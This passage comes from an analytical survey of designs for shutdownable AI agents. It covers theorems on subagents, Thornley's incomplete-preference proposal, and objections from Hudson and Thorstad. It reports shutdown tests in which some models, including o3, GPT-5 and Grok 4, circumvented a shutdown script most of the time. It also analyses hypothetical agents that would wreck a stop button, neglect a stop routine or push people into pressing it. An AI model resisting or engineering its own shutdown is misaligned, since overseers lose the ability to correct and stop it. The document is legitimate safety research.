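When the agent acts over many steps, it may create subagents, so the designers build in a rule that each one inherits the five components. Another theorem limits the chance of any violation when the agent has learned the components imperfectly, but its conditions are very restrictive. Each safety margin must exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the first four weights plus B times the fifth. The margin for low impact is smaller than the fourth weight, and M is more than four times that weight because the first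 three weights are larger. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9. Raising the weights does not help, since M rises with them.

The limit on violations also contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per round. For γ below 1/9, this factor exceeds 400 million after ten rounds, so the limit is meaningless unless errors are tiny compared with the margins. The theorem guarantees little about an agent that plans far ahead, the kind most likely to build subagents.

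Inheritance can also fail if an attacker overwrites the components. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever violate the requirements, because such a procedure could also decide whether any given program will ever stop (the halting problem). The check is feasible over a fixed number of steps. The paper's main results are theorems, and the paper leaves the development of reliable measures of honesty and impact for agents that work for hours to later research.

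### No preference between different lengths

Thornley's agents, which have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, need no compensation either. Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses X and sometimes Y.

Lacking a preference differs from being exactly indifferent. If two options have equal utility, adding 0.01 to one settles the choice, which is why a small error in a compensatory reward matters. Thornley's agent still lacks a preference between a short course and a long one after any improvement to either. Similarly, someone might always prefer mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, yet have no preference between pistachio and either one. No single scale of utility can represent such preferences.

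To train them, Thornley reduces the reward when an agent repeatedly chooses the same length, and prevents it from remembering which lengths it chose before. The agent's best policy is then to choose randomly between lengths and do as well as possible within each. Thornley and co-authors reported in 2025 that this worked for simple agents. Cullen and colleagues later had similar success with deep agents, but the scores they used do not measure whether an agent keeps a button working.

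Outside a gridworld, choosing at random should rarely mean resisting shutdown half the time, which would be a poor result. Resisting shutdown there rarely guarantees a longer run than allowing it, and both options leave every length possible. Under Thornley's further conditions, the agent ignores how likely each length is when it chooses between such options, so it won't give up anything to resist shutdown or to cause it.

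For the construction project, this improves on compensation. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to a run that ends early and one that does not, and among short runs it prefers those with less damage from machines that keep going. Leaving out the stop routine would gain the agent 0.005 and lose it 500, so it writes the routine. Without that preference, it would leave the routine out.

Repairing the frayed cable, by contrast, changes only how likely each length is, and the agent won't give up anything to change that. Thornley's proposal therefore gives the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown, if its preferences cover the consequences, but no reason to maintain the button.

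Incomplete preferences can also expose an agent to a series of trades that leaves it paying for something it could have had for free. An agent that noticed this might complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that the agent can instead make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but designers only need to be able to train an agent to do it.

Hudson objects that Thornley's decision rule can reduce performance and treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed. An agent that ignores how likely each trajectory length is might plan for the one case in a million in which the shutdown fails. Such plans resemble the bets of an indifferent agent, and the agent's owners would bear the losses when the shutdown works.

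### Whether an agent may cause its own shutdown

Thorstad disputes part of the problem that all these designs try to solve. Thornley, like Soares and colleagues, requires that an agent neither prevent nor cause the pressing of its shutdown button. Thorstad keeps the ban on preventing a shutdown request but drops the ban on causing one, because it may be good for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. He also requires good shutdown behaviour only in specified circumstances, and his paper focuses on cases where the agent's actions would cause an existential catastrophe. He leaves the repair of safety measures as a separate question.

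Thorstad doubts that the evidence shows how hard the remaining problem is. In the shutdown tests by Schlatter and colleagues, models worked through mathematics problems and learned partway through that asking for the next one would run a script to shut them down. To continue, they had to get around the script. Three of the 13 models tested, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, did so between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind found that explaining to three leading models how to shut themselves down eliminated the resistance. Thorstad concludes that much of the resistance may come from unclear requests.

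That is a reasonable reading of one test, but that test concerns requests that have already arrived. The agent in Theorem 6 complies with every request and still leaves the machinery running.

Thorstad also argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem, among which he counts Thornley's, impose a high "safety tax" in lost performance. Exact indifference imposes a low one because, before a press, the agent sacrifices nothing by the standard of its current goal, which is also why it neglects the stop routine.

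The button would be easier to protect if designers dropped the ban on causing shutdown. They could then give the agent m more utility after a press than indifference requires, so that it would have an incentive to keep the button working. If people press a working button with probability p, keeping it in order is worth pm to the agent, and making sure that somebody presses it is worth a further (1 − p)m. For a button that people use one time in a hundred, m would have to exceed 1 to stop the agent from wrecking it for a gain of 0.01. But with m at 1, the agent would also give up as much as 0.99 to bring about a press.

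This ratio gets worse as people need the button less often. An agent that cannot reach the button itself might do harm to make people press it, which is why Soares and colleagues forbade causing a press. Thorstad's reason for lifting the ban covers only agents heading for a catastrophe, but the excess compensation would give every agent that received it a reason to cause a press. The excess would not help with the stop routine either, because the compensation would still cancel any loss the running machines caused after a press.
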